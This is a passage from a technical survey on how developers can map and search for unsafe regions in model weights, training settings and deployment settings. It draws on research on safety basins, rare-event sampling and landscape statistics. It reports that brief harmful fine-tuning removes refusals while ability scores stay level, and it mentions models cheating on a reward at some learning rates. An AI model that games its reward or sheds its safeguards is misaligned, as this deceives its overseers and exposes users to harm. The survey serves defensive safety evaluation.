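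The fine-tuning directions fell between these extremes. They took Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point:

- Towards an official later version of the same model, trained on similar data, the slice looked like a random one.
- Towards a version fine-tuned on the Alpaca instruction data, the basin was narrower and its edge sharper.
- Towards a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful data, safety collapsed quickly, while scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

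A developer who tracked only the ability scores along that last path would have seen nothing wrong. This is direct evidence that performance can stay level where safety changes sharply, though it comes from weights rather than configurations.

Peng and colleagues described the basin shape as unique to safety, because their scores for mathematics, history and policy changed gradually. Chen and colleagues found basins for ordinary abilities too, but only when they marked each generated answer as right or wrong. When they scored the probability the model gave to the right answer, the surface was smooth. The sharpness of a basin's edge therefore depends partly on the scoring. Chen and colleagues argue that scoring is not the whole explanation, because altered models inside the basin often worded their answers differently and still got them right.

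### What the noise-based guarantee covers

A few random slices might not be typical, so Chen and colleagues tested a sample of directions and used the Clopper–Pearson method to turn the number that caused no loss of safety into a lower limit on the true share. For Qwen2.5-7B on AdvBench, they are 99% confident that more than 90% of random directions cause no loss of safety when the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of 0.01.

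They also prove a guarantee about fine-tuning. It concerns a *smoothed* model, which adds fresh random noise to its weights before it answers. Two clouds of noise whose centres are close together contain almost the same models, so their average scores can't differ much, however steep the landscape is between them. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, *p* the average safety score of the original model with noise added (from 0 to 1, where higher is safer), and Δ the length of the change that fine-tuning makes to the weights. The smoothed fine-tuned model then has an average score of at least

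Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − Δ/σ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*.

This guarantee holds for movement in any direction, including the worst one, but the distances are tiny. Chen and colleagues' example has σ = 0.003 and *p* = 0.9. Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28, the guaranteed score falls to 0.5 when Δ reaches 1.28 × 0.003, or about 0.0038. At a distance of 0.01, it is 0.02. By comparison, the noise itself has a length of more than 250, because it changes about 7 billion weights at once. If Adam trains all of those weights at a learning rate of 0.00002 with no warm-up, its first step moves most of them by about 0.00002 each, for a total distance of about 1.7. That is over 400 times the distance at which the guaranteed score falls to 0.5.

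The guarantee also covers only the average score of noisy copies on the chosen benchmark, not the noise-free fine-tuned model that a developer would normally release. Chen and colleagues also give a result for a single noisy copy, but it requires a limit on how fast the benchmark score can change as the weights change. A score that jumps when an answer switches from refusal to compliance has no such limit.

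A wider basin would strengthen the guarantee in proportion to σ. Chen and colleagues tried to widen it by adding noise to the weights of a small language model (127 million weights) during training. The model tolerated more noise and lost less performance in later fine-tuning. This suggests that the method reduces forgetting, but it does not show that it would protect refusals in a large chatbot.

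### Return landscapes in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the network that chooses a robot's or a game player's actions. Researchers have mapped how small changes to a policy's weights affect its *return*, the total reward it collects in one episode. The return landscape is the surface formed by the return over the policy's weights.

Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood*, studied simulated robots that learn to run. They moved each policy in directions that training would take it, rather than in random directions. They took 600 policies for a four-legged robot, produced by three training methods, and made 1,000 updated copies of each, using a single training step on a different batch of data for each copy. They then ran each copy for 1,000 time steps and recorded its return.

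Policies with similar average returns had very different chances of failure. Rahn and colleagues measured the *left-tail probability*, the chance that an update leaves the return below half its most common value. If a policy's return after an update is usually near 4,000, this is the chance of a return between 0 and 2,000. The probability was close to zero for some policies and as high as roughly 10% for others.

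The failures were sudden. In two other tasks, a failing policy usually earned reward as fast as a successful one until it made a misstep. In one task it then fell over, ending the episode. In the other it got stuck in a position that earned little reward, and only sometimes recovered. A developer could not tell from an average return that one more training step could cause such a failure.

Rahn and colleagues also measured the return along lines between pairs of policies. It often collapsed between policies from different training runs, but almost never between policies from the same run, even when hundreds of thousands of updates separated them. This suggested that a stable policy might be easy to reach from a fragile one. They therefore tested each proposed update by sampling the updates that could follow it, and rejected it if the worst of those outcomes became too bad. Forty steps of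 this procedure reduced the left-tail probability more than forty ordinary steps did.

Such sampling takes a lot of computation, and Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer looked for a method that needs less in *Moments Matter* (2026). They trained a network to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised policies for which that distribution had heavy tails. The table shows the standard deviation of returns after a random update, averaged over ten seeds. PPO is a standard training method.

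| Task | PPO | Rejecting updates, as in Rahn and colleagues | Penalty on heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 106 | 89 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 265 | 370 | 413 |
| Hopper | 234 | 207 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 799 | 643 | 196 |

The penalty reduced the spread by about 75% in Hopper and Walker2D. In HalfCheetah, both the penalty and rejecting updates increased the spread. Jabs and colleagues suggest that ordinary training was already stable there because its predictions of return matched the real variation more closely.

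In *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution*, Nisioti, Cossu and colleagues (2026) measured the width of a policy's neighbourhood, which is the amount of random weight noise at which half of the altered policies stop solving the task. Evolution strategies, which train a policy by scoring noisy copies of it, produced wider neighbourhoods than PPO. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' finding that training with noise makes a model more tolerant of noise.

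Some landscapes may be too rough for any map with evenly spaced points. In *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization*, Wang, Herbert and Gao (2023) analysed tasks with no time limit, in which each step's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before. Suppose a small change to the policy produces a difference in behaviour that grows as e^(λ*t*). If λ exceeds −log γ, the difference grows faster than the rewards' importance shrinks. They then guarantee only that the change in return is at most a constant times the weight change raised to the power −log γ/λ. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.02, that power is about 0.5, so making the weight change 100 times smaller lowers this limit only tenfold. The return is smooth if the task has a time limit and its dynamics are smooth.

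All of these reinforcement-learning experiments measured performance. A robot's fall resembles a safety failure, but none of the experiments tested whether a policy with a high return behaves in a way its designers would forbid.

### How far can a slice be trusted?

A random slice covers very little of the movement that matters for fine-tuning. Take a fixed direction, such as the one that a particular fine-tuning run follows, and a random direction of length 1. In *d* dimensions, the random direction has *d* components whose squares add up to 1. No component is special, so each square averages 1/*d*, and the typical size of any one component is

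1/√*d*.

In a model with 8 billion weights, moving a distance of 1 in a random direction moves the model only about 0.00001 along the fine-tuning direction.

AsFT reports that Llama-2 became unsafe after moving 0.0099 along the harmful direction. If the scale is the same as in Peng and colleagues' slices, a random slice out to α = 0.5 moves about 0.000006 along that direction, less than a thousandth of the distance to the unsafe region. The slice could therefore look perfectly flat whether or not that region existed. Drawing more random directions hardly helps, because nearly all of them have a similarly small component along the harmful direction.

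Even a sizeable set of dangerous directions would be hard to notice by taking random steps in weight space. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, prove that a random step of length 1 has a squared component of about *k*/*d* within any fixed set of *k* perpendicular directions, where *d* is the number of parameters. With 1,000 dangerous directions in a model with 8 billion parameters, the component before squaring is about 0.00035.

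Random directions could not show the path of a real fine-tuning run, so Peng and colleagues plotted these runs on slices that passed through the original and fine-tuned weights. On these slices, training on 100 harmful examples moved LLaMA2 out of the basin, while adding 100 safe examples kept it inside. Their random slices are still good evidence about damage to the weights, such as rounding errors, if that damage has no particular pattern.

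The calculation also undermines part of *AsFT*'s explanation, that moving perpendicular to the alignment direction makes a model unsafe. Almost every random direction is nearly perpendicular to it, yet Peng and colleagues found that models could move a long way in random directions and stay safe, so being perpendicular can't be what makes a direction dangerous. *AsFT* does report that harmful directions are closer to perpendicular (average cosine similarity 0.0006) than random ones (0.0085). But independent random directions across all 7 billion weights would give about 0.00001, so that comparison probably used a smaller or more structured space.

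If the alignment direction is a single line, the AsFT penalty applies to nearly all of any weight change, so it may work mainly by keeping the model close to where it started. Comparing AsFT with a plain penalty on distance would help test this. In the same tests, the model gave unsafe answers 14.5% of the time with Lisa, an existing defence that also limits how far the weights drift, and 4.1% of the time with AsFT. However, Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways, so this comparison doesn't establish whether AsFT works mainly by limiting distance.

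Random slices can also misrepresent the shape of a surface. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, show that the expected curvature of a random slice depends only on the average curvature over all directions. At a point where the surface curves downward in some directions but upward in 100 more directions than that, a random slice often looks like the bottom of a valley. They recommend slicing along the directions of strongest upward and downward curvature, and they tested this on image classifiers with up to about 7 million weights. They studied prediction error, but the geometry is the same for any smooth measure.

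Springer and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on a harmless, unrelated task can still move a model along the few directions that matter for safety. The 1/√*d* calculation implies that such a task should hardly touch those directions, but it assumes that the weights move at random, and they argue that training does not work that way. Even if the first steps avoid the sensitive directions, the curvature of the new task's loss landscape can bend the path towards them. Under their assumptions, movement into those directions grows at least as fast as the square of training time early on, and the resulting damage at least as fast as the fourth power. If both grow at exactly these rates, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. They measure damage as the fall in the probability of ideal answers, so their theorem does not predict a refusal rate.

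Fine-tuning can also make an earlier map out of date. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that safety training leaves the landscape flatter, and that harmless fine-tuning then makes it sharp again in the late layers. A model that tolerated noise before a customer fine-tuned it might not tolerate the same noise afterwards. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) describes a way to allow for this by measuring how much safety changes per unit of movement along a chosen direction, both on a straight line from the original weights and between successive points in a real training run.

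Developers who expect customers to fine-tune a model could therefore choose slices that match what the customers are likely to do. They could fine-tune the model on ten typical datasets, then test 20 points on the line between the original model and each fine-tuned one. With 80 requests per point, this would take ten fine-tuning runs and 16,000 answers, half as many answers as one of Peng and colleagues' planes. These slices would show how far the model can move in ten likely directions before it becomes unsafe, but not which learning rates are safe. Changing the learning rate can change the direction as well as the distance, so the developers would have to train at several rates and measure the safety of each resulting model.

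## Does the curse of dimensionality rule out finding unsafe regions?

The curse of dimensionality doesn't rule out finding an unsafe region in a space with many parameters, though it does rule out mapping the whole space in detail. A full map needs a measurement at every combination of values, and each added parameter multiplies the number of combinations. Finding a region takes only one measurement inside it, so the number of measurements needed depends on how much of the space the region fills. A developer can therefore find large regions and regions that depend on only a few parameters.

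### Why a full map is out of reach

A grid with *k* values for each of *d* parameters has *k*^*d* points. With ten values each, two parameters give 100 configurations and nine give a billion. Conversely, a fixed budget of *N* trials on a grid allows only *N*^(1/*d*) values per parameter. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) gives the example of 60 trials and six parameters, which allows about two values for each.

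Pedersen measured how much computation such a map takes for differential evolution. Pedersen fixed the crossover probability *CR* at 0.9 and varied the population size *NP* (up to 300) and the weight *F* (up to 2) over a 40 by 40 grid, which gives 1,600 configurations. Pedersen drew four of these maps, using either two or all twelve of the benchmark problems and either short or long runs.

The smooth valley described earlier appeared in roughly the same place in all four maps. It was narrower when the runs were short, and larger populations did well only in long runs. Pedersen warns that the landscape might look very different if *CR* varied too. The longest job took five days, and adding *CR* at the same resolution would have extended it to more than six months.

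The thesis also studies an optimizer with nine behavioural parameters, and Pedersen estimates that a similar grid for it would take more than two billion years. The table shows the times on the 1.5 GHz laptop used for the thesis. The last column multiplies each grid time by 40^7, to allow for seven more parameters.

| Benchmark problems | Evaluations per run | Two-parameter grid | Tuner | Nine-parameter grid |
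|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and Rosenbrock | 6,000 | 1 h 22 min | 5 min | 26 million years |
| Sphere and Rosenbrock | 60,000 | 14 h 4 min | 35 min | 263 million years |
| All twelve | 6,000 | 12 h 1 min | 22 min | 225 million years |
| All twelve | 60,000 | 119 h 18 min | 3 h 7 min | 2.2 billion years |

The tuner, local unimodal sampling, ran five searches of 40 trials each. It found the valley every time, in a small fraction of the time the grid took, but it left most of the landscape unmeasured.

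### What faster computers change

At this resolution, each extra parameter multiplies the work by 40. A machine a million times faster than the laptop could map five parameters in under eight hours and six in about thirteen days, but nine would still take about 2,200 years.

Lowering the resolution helps much more. Neighbouring points in a smooth valley have similar scores, so a coarser grid might have shown the same shape. With five values per parameter instead of 40, the nine-parameter grid shrinks from 262 trillion points to about two million. The laptop would need about 17 years to evaluate them, and a thousand laptops would need about six days. The figure of two billion years therefore applies only to the 40-value grid, and a developer can learn a good deal about nine parameters with less computing time.

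Neural networks are harder to map because each trial takes longer and there are often more settings. Ferreira and colleagues tuned fourteen settings of a small language model, with five minutes of training per trial. Trying every combination of five values per setting would take about 58,000 years on one processor. Two values per setting would still take 57 days, and can easily miss a region between them. The largest complete map in ExaTune's collection covers 112,320 configurations of a classical model trained on a small table of data.

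### Hitting a region takes fewer trials than mapping the space

Suppose an unsafe region fills a fraction *p* of the space, and a developer picks configurations uniformly at random. The chance that *T* trials all miss the region is (1 − *p*)^*T*. Setting this to 5% gives

*T* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*.

The number of parameters does not appear in the formula. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* derives the same result for the chance of finding a region of good configurations. So the earlier figure of 74 trials for a region that fills 4% of the space holds whether the space has two parameters or two hundred.

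Dimension matters because it can make *p* very small. If a region spans a fifth of the range of every parameter it depends on, each of those parameters divides the region's share of the space by five. The table shows the effect in a space with nine parameters.

| Parameters the region depends on | Share of the space | Random trials for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 14 |
| 2 | 4% | 74 |
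| 3 | 0.8% | 373 |
| 5 | 0.032% | about 9,400 |
| 9 | 0.00005% | about 5.9 million |

A grid with five evenly spaced values per parameter would be certain to hit any of these regions that forms a single block, and it takes 1,953,125 trials. That is fewer than the 5.9 million random trials in the last row, so random sampling doesn't avoid the curse of dimensionality when a region depends on all nine parameters.

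Random sampling does much better than a grid when only a few parameters matter. Bergstra and Bengio (2012), in *Random Search for Hyper-Parameter Optimization*, explain why with nine trials and two parameters, only one of which affects the result. A three-by-three grid tests three values of the important parameter, three times each, while nine random trials test nine different values.

The fraction *p* also depends on the ranges and scales the developer chooses. Suppose the learning rate can lie between 0.00001 and 0.1, and a model becomes unsafe below 0.0001. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold step gets equal space, the unsafe part is a quarter of the range, and 11 trials are enough. If the developer samples uniformly instead, the unsafe part is less than 0.1% of the range, and finding it takes about 3,300 trials. A region outside the chosen range has *p* = 0, so no number of trials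 will find it.

### How many parameters matter?

A function has a *low effective dimension* when most of its variation comes from a few of its inputs. Bergstra and Bengio tested for this by training neural networks to classify images while varying seven settings. They used a statistical model called a Gaussian process to estimate how strongly accuracy depended on each setting. Between one and four of the seven mattered, depending on the set of images. The learning rate always mattered, but the other important settings differed between sets, so nobody could have designed a suitable small grid in advance. Eight random trials did as well as or better than grid searches that averaged 100 trials.

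Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, estimated the effective number of settings, γ, from the scores alone. A loss surface is shaped roughly like a bowl near its lowest point, so the share of configurations within δ of the best score is proportional to δ^(γ/2). Halving δ halves that share when γ = 2, but reduces it by only 29% when γ = 1. They sampled about 500 to 1,000 random configurations per model and estimated γ = 1 for two language models with five settings and γ = 2 for three image classifiers with seven.

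Both experiments measured performance, but safety may depend on different parameters. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, training at three learning rates produced the same reward but very different amounts of cheating. A developer who judged settings by their effect on the reward might have dropped the learning rate from the search.

The bowl shape also holds only for the better configurations, which made up 34% to 57% of the search space in the main experiments by Lourie and colleagues. They found that the worst configurations behaved less regularly and varied more between seeds. An unsafe region could lie among either the worst configurations or the good ones.

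Safety measures may sometimes have a low effective dimension too. Temperature affected the PreSafe models' failures more than top-p or top-k did. In Li and colleagues' work, the arrangement of the verifier's mistakes mattered much more than their number. But these experiments varied only two or three settings, so they can't show how many would matter in a full training recipe.

A developer does not need to know in advance which parameters matter. After a random trial finds an unsafe configuration, the developer can move one parameter at a time to a distant value and test again, which takes nine more trials for nine parameters. If the unsafe region is a single block, the parameters that matter are the ones whose change restores safety. This works even when the danger comes from a combination of two settings, because changing either one removes it.

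### The cost of judging each configuration

A trial in the unsafe region helps only if the safety test detects the problem. If 1% of a configuration's answers are unsafe, 100 independent prompts will produce at least one unsafe answer with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 299 prompts.

The developer then has to choose between testing more configurations and testing each one more thoroughly. The table assumes that the region fills 4% of the space, 1% of answers inside it are unsafe, and all answers outside it are safe. Each row gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe answer.

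| Prompts per configuration | Configurations | Total answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,488 | 7,488 |
| 100 | 117 | 11,700 |
| 299 | 78 | 23,322 |

For training settings, every configuration needs its own training run, so the bottom row usually takes the least work. For deployment settings, a new configuration takes almost no extra work, so the developer does best to change the settings for every prompt. But a single unsafe answer doesn't show that a configuration exceeds the limit, so the developer would have to test that configuration again with more prompts. If safe configurations occasionally give unsafe answers too, many of the configurations the developer retests will turn out to be within the limit.

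The prompts also have to be varied. A hundred rewordings of one request are not a hundred independent tests, and in Larsen's experiments, unstable refusals clustered by topic.

Rarer behaviour takes far more answers to detect. If one answer in a million is unsafe, a developer needs about three million answers from a single configuration for a 95% chance of seeing an unsafe one. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) points out that behaviour this rare could still occur thousands of times a day in a widely used model.

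### Spreading the trials evenly

Purely random trials leave gaps and clusters. *Latin hypercube sampling* spreads them more evenly over each parameter's range. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* describes the procedure:

1. Choose the number of trials, *n*, and divide every parameter's range into *n* equal strips.
2. For each parameter, shuffle the numbers from 1 to *n*.
3. For the first trial, take the first number in each shuffled list, and draw a random value from the strip with that number.
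4. Continue down the lists until all *n* trials have values.

With five trials, the shuffled lists might be 3, 1, 5, 2, 4 for the learning rate and 2, 5, 4, 1, 3 for the KL penalty. The first trial would then use the third strip of learning rates and the second strip of penalties. Each strip of each parameter gets exactly one trial.

This helps most when a region depends on a single parameter. Ten such trials are certain to hit a region that spans a fifth of one parameter's range, because the region always contains at least one whole strip. Ten purely random trials would miss it about 11% of the time.

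The gain largely disappears for regions that depend on several parameters. Bergstra and Bengio simulated a search for a hidden box that filled 1% of a space with three or five dimensions. Some boxes were cubes and others were long and thin. Latin hypercube sampling found them no more often than random sampling would. Sobol sequences, another method for spacing points evenly, did a few percentage points better. Most grids did worst, especially on the long, thin boxes.

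*Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) likewise concludes that evenly spread samples do not seem to beat random ones significantly. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* is more favourable and cites deep-learning experiments from 2017 in which evenly spaced sequences consistently beat random search. Either way, evenly spread samples can still miss a tiny region. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, warn that designs that fill the space evenly may miss failure regions altogether when the budget is small.

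### Sampling where trouble is likely

A developer who suspects that high learning rates are dangerous can put more trials there. Unsafe configurations will then be overrepresented in the sample, and *importance sampling* corrects for this:

1. Choose a sampling distribution *q* that favours the suspected area. Let *π* be the original distribution, such as the uniform one.
2. Draw *B* configurations from *q* and measure the safety of each.
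3. Give each unsafe configuration the weight *π*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), and each safe one zero.
4. Add up the weights and divide by *B*. The result estimates the unsafe region's share of the space.

For example, a developer might put 80 of 100 trials in the top fifth of learning rates. Uniform sampling would put 20 there, so each unsafe configuration in that fifth gets a weight of 20/80, or 0.25. If 16 of the 80 are unsafe and none of the other 20 are, the estimated unsafe share is 16 × 0.25/100, or 4%. The developer also gets 16 unsafe configurations to study, compared with about four from uniform sampling.

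A wrong guess makes the search worse. If the 4% region actually lies among the lower learning rates, the 20 trials there have a 36% chance of all missing it, compared with 1.7% for 100 uniform trials. When they all miss, the estimate is zero, and the developer can't tell from the result that the guess was wrong.

Booth and Renganathan study failures in engineering simulations that take a lot of compute, such as airflow around a wing. They found that importance sampling's estimates varied too much when they could run only a few simulations, because choosing a good *q* requires some knowledge of where the failures are. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared several ways to estimate the probability of rare language model outputs and found the same weakness. Importance sampling over input texts often failed to find any input that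 triggered the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero.

### Approaching a rare region in stages

*Multilevel splitting* reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. It needs a warning score *h*(*x*) that rises as a configuration gets closer to being unsafe. Let *L*₁, *L*₂ and so on be increasing levels of that score, ending with the level *L*ₖ at which a configuration counts as unsafe. Then

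P(*h* ≥ *L*ₖ) = P(*h* ≥ *L*₁) × P(*h* ≥ *L*₂ given *h* ≥ *L*₁) × … × P(*h* ≥ *L*ₖ given *h* ≥ *L*ₖ₋₁).

The adaptive version sets the levels as it goes. For uniform sampling over configurations, it works like this:

1. Draw 1,000 configurations at random and compute the warning score of each.
2. Set the first level so that the top tenth of the scores reach it.
3. Discard the rest, and copy the survivors until there are 1,000 again.
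4. Make a series of small random changes to each copy. Accept a change only if the copy stays within the allowed ranges and its score stays at or above the level.
5. Set the next level from the new scores, and repeat until the level reaches *L*ₖ.
6. Multiply the fractions that survived at each level.

If one configuration in a million is unsafe, this takes six levels, because 0.1^6 is one in a million. With ten small changes per copy between levels, the total is about 51,000 measurements, compared with about three million for random sampling. That could be practical for deployment settings, but 51,000 training runs would be far too many for most recipes.

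Parulekar and Liu applied splitting to small language models with one, two or four layers. They estimated the chance that a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice, using tokens for which that chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The true values came from an earlier benchmark with about 4.3 billion random inputs. Their warning score was the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it reached zero exactly when the target became the top choice. They made the small changes to the model's internal activations instead of the input text, because activations can change gradually.

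Splitting avoided many of the zero estimates that importance sampling produced. It was also less biased than the strongest competing method, though its errors varied more from token to token. The competing method tended to overestimate the probabilities, so it did better when Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, as a developer worried about catastrophic failures might. Parulekar and Liu estimated the probability of outputs rather than the size of a region of settings. Subset simulation, which Booth and Renganathan describe, is closer to that second problem. It searches a simulator's inputs by starting with an easier failure threshold and gradually tightening it.

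### Why splitting needs a graded warning

If the only measurement is pass or fail, every safe configuration has the same score, so splitting has no top tenth to keep and is no better than random sampling. A measured rate of unsafe answers can have the same problem. If two configurations have true rates of 0.01% and 0.001%, a test with 100 prompts will almost always return zero for both.

A developer who can read the model's token probabilities has a finer signal. In the earlier example of a harmful request, the chance of a compliant opening rose from 0.05% at a temperature of 0.5 to 6.3% at 1.5. By averaging such probabilities over many requests, the developer could rank configurations that had not produced any harmful answers. The weight-space maps by Chen and colleagues suggest why this might work, since they were smooth when scored by the probability of the right answer. Those maps were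 for ordinary abilities, so applying the result to safety is an inference.

A developer can't simply train a model to supply the warning. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) considers an ideal score for text generation, the probability that an unfinished output will end in the rare event. Before the first token, this score equals the probability the developer wants to estimate. The score is also hard to learn from examples, because an event with probability μ appears only about once in 1/μ ordinary runs.

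A graded score can also rise towards a harmless area. The copies will then gather there, and splitting may discard the few configurations that were close to an unsafe region. Repeating the splitting run several times from different random starts partly checks for this.

### Which regions can a developer find?

With 300 training runs and a reliable safety test, random sampling has a 95% chance of hitting any region that fills at least 1% of the space. That includes a region that spans a fifth of the range of two parameters, or half the range of six. If the region spans a fifth of the range of five parameters, the chance drops to about 9%. Deployment settings allow many more trials, and 10,000 trials would probably hit even that region.

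A search can find smaller regions when a warning score rises gradually towards them and it is practical to repeat the measurement thousands of times. The hardest case is a region that is narrow in many parameters at once, with no change in the safety measure nearby. Random trials almost never hit such a region, and splitting has no change in the score to guide it. A developer might still find the region through an incident or an understanding of how the system works. A tuner that also records *s* may find it if performance happens to improve towards the region.

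Such a region is also hard to enter by accident, but if many people are choosing settings, one of them may still enter it. If a million operators each picked nine deployment settings at random, there would be a 40% chance that at least one landed in a region spanning a fifth of each setting's range.

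## Which landscape-mapping methods from optimizer tuning apply to safety?

Tuning researchers describe landscapes with various statistics, most of which a developer could calculate from safety measurements instead of performance scores. These statistics can help a developer choose which parameters to vary and how closely to space the tests, but they can't reveal an unsafe region that no test has reached. So far, researchers have applied them almost entirely to performance. Most of those performance landscapes were fairly smooth, with one main basin of good configurations, but safety landscapes may not be.

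| Tool | Question about performance | Possible question about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Moran's I | Do neighbouring configurations score alike? | Do unsafe configurations cluster? |
| Ruggedness | How much does the score change from step to step? | How far apart can safety tests be? |
| Fitness-distance correlation | Do scores improve steadily towards the best configuration? | Does the unsafe rate rise on the way to an unsafe region? |
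| Local optima network | How many basins are there, and how easily does a search move between them? | Is the unsafe region one area or several? |
| Exploratory landscape analysis | Which well-understood problems does this one resemble? | Does the safety landscape have a simple shape? |
| Variance decomposition and REVAC | Which parameters affect the score? | Which parameters affect safety? |

### Do unsafe configurations cluster?

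Moran's I comes from spatial statistics. It measures how closely each cell of a map resembles its neighbours:

*I* = (*N*/*W*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*) / Σᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x̄*)².

Here *N* is the number of cells, *x*ᵢ is the value in cell *i*, and *x̄* is the mean. The weight *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if cells *i* and *j* share a side and 0 otherwise, and *W* is the sum of the weights. A clearly positive result means neighbouring cells tend to have similar values. A chessboard pattern gives −1, and a random arrangement gives −1/(*N* − 1) on average.

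Suppose a developer tests every combination of ten learning rates and ten KL penalties and marks each configuration 1 if unsafe and 0 if safe. The only unsafe configurations form a 2 by 2 block away from the edge of the grid.

1. The mean is 0.04, so unsafe cells deviate from it by 0.96 and safe cells by −0.04. The squared deviations add up to 3.84.
2. The grid has 180 pairs of cells that share a side. In 4 pairs both cells are unsafe, in 8 only one is, and in 168 both are safe.
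3. The products of the deviations add up to 4(0.96²) − 8(0.96 × 0.04) + 168(0.04²) = 3.648.
4. The formula counts every pair twice, so the sum becomes 7.296 and *W* is 360. Moran's I is (100/360) × 7.296/3.84, or about 0.53.

A random arrangement averages −0.010, so the clustering is obvious. Four unsafe cells in the interior, with no two sharing a side, would give −0.05.

With a single unsafe cell in the interior, Moran's I is −0.012, almost the chance value. It is −0.007 if the cell is on an edge and −0.001 if it is in a corner, so the statistic cannot distinguish a single-cell hazard from chance, wherever it lies. A developer who looked only at Moran's I might conclude that the map held nothing of interest. If every tested cell is safe, Moran's I is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

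Recording each cell's failure rate instead of pass or fail helps. If the rate is 100% in the unsafe cell, 50% in its four neighbours and zero everywhere else, Moran's I rises to about 0.52, as long as the unsafe cell is at least two steps from the edge.

### Clustering in a real safety map

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) published a small safety map in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* while designing a training set to make a model refuse harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. They fine-tuned a version of Llama 3.1 8B on three amounts of safety data, each combined with five amounts of data meant to prevent needless refusals, and tested every combination on 2,000 harmful prompts. The unsafe rates ranged from 1.05% to 1.95%.

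Moran's I for these 15 rates is about 0.52, compared with −0.07 expected by chance, so neighbouring mixtures had similar rates. The clustering mostly reflects a trend in which more safety data made the model slightly safer. This result gives no information about mixtures outside the tested range.

The same researchers measured unsafe rates for a model with 8 billion weights over a larger grid of 108 configurations, combining six learning rates, three numbers of epochs and six batch sizes. The grid maps safety jointly over these training settings, which the experiments described earlier did not do. Li, Yu and colleagues used the map to choose settings and published the results as charts, without landscape statistics. They report consistently good results on a score that combines safety with needless refusals, but they calculated it for only 60 of the configurations, leaving out the two highest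 learning rates.

### How far apart can the tests be?

Computing Moran's I requires measurements of neighbouring configurations, and a random sample of a large space contains almost no neighbours. If a developer picks 300 configurations at random from a grid with nine parameters and ten values each, the chance that the sample contains even one pair a single step apart is less than one in a thousand.

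A random walk avoids this problem. The developer starts at one configuration, moves one parameter by one step, measures the result and repeats. The *autocorrelation* is the correlation between measurements a given number of steps apart. It drops quickly if the landscape is rugged, but if it stays high over several steps, the landscape is smooth along the walk and the developer can space tests more widely.

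Pushak (2022) warns in *Algorithm Configuration Landscapes* that one walk may not represent the whole landscape, because a small change can matter a great deal in one region and hardly at all in another. Weight space has a similar problem, since *AsFT* found that models tolerated much larger movements in some directions than in others. A developer should therefore start walks in several places and space the tests closely enough for the most rugged one.

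Sampling noise makes a landscape look more rugged than it is. Suppose unsafe rates average 2% and vary between configurations with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Testing each configuration with 100 independent prompts adds a standard error of about 1.4 points. Even if neighbouring configurations had identical true rates, their measured rates would have a correlation of only 1/(1 + 1.4²), or about 0.34.

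### Does the unsafe rate rise near the region?

*Fitness-distance correlation* is the correlation between a configuration's score and its distance from the nearest best configuration. When lower scores are better, a value near 1 means that scores improve steadily toward the optimum. For safety, a developer could correlate the unsafe rate with distance from the nearest known unsafe configuration. A strongly negative correlation would mean that the unsafe rate rises toward that configuration, as multilevel splitting requires of its warning score.

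The statistic can be misleading in both directions. Pushak notes that the function 1/*x* + √*x* has a single valley, yet its correlation is about −0.006 over values of *x* between 0.0001 and 10. Conversely, a 10 by 10 grid with one unsafe cell in the fifth row and fifth column gives −0.24, although the other 99 cells are all equally safe. The whole correlation comes from the unsafe cell, which is at distance zero. The developer should leave that cell out of the calculation and use measured rates for the rest.

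### Is the unsafe region one area or several?

A *local optima network* summarises a landscape as points and links. Each point stands for a basin, the group of configurations from which step-by-step improvement leads to the same local optimum. A link's strength is the chance that a random jump from one basin, followed by step-by-step improvement, ends in the other. For safety, the local optima would be peaks in the unsafe rate. Several weakly linked peaks would suggest that a search starting near one could easily miss the others.

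Pushak criticises how researchers have built these networks. Treimun-Costa and colleagues mapped a genetic algorithm with three parameters and found several local optima, but they treated the average of repeated runs as exact, so noise may have created some of them. Pushak's own test for a single basin allows for noise:

1. Measure every configuration on a grid several times and calculate a confidence interval for each.
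2. Start at the best configuration.
3. For every other configuration, look for a path along which the true loss could rise or stay level at each step without leaving the confidence intervals.
4. If a configuration has no such path, reject the hypothesis of a single basin.

A developer could reverse this test by starting at the configuration with the highest unsafe rate and looking for paths along which the rate never rises. A configuration that no such path reaches would indicate a second peak. Using few prompts widens the confidence intervals, which makes paths easier to find, so the test could miss the second peak.

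Pushak's data also show why developers should repeat surprising measurements. In one map, error appeared to spike sharply at a single value of one setting. Four of the five runs at that value had exceeded a time limit and were scored as complete failures. When Pushak repeated the measurements with more values of that setting, the spike disappeared. In safety testing, though, a rare failure could also disappear when the test is repeated, so developers should look at the original answers before dismissing it.

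### What a small sample can describe

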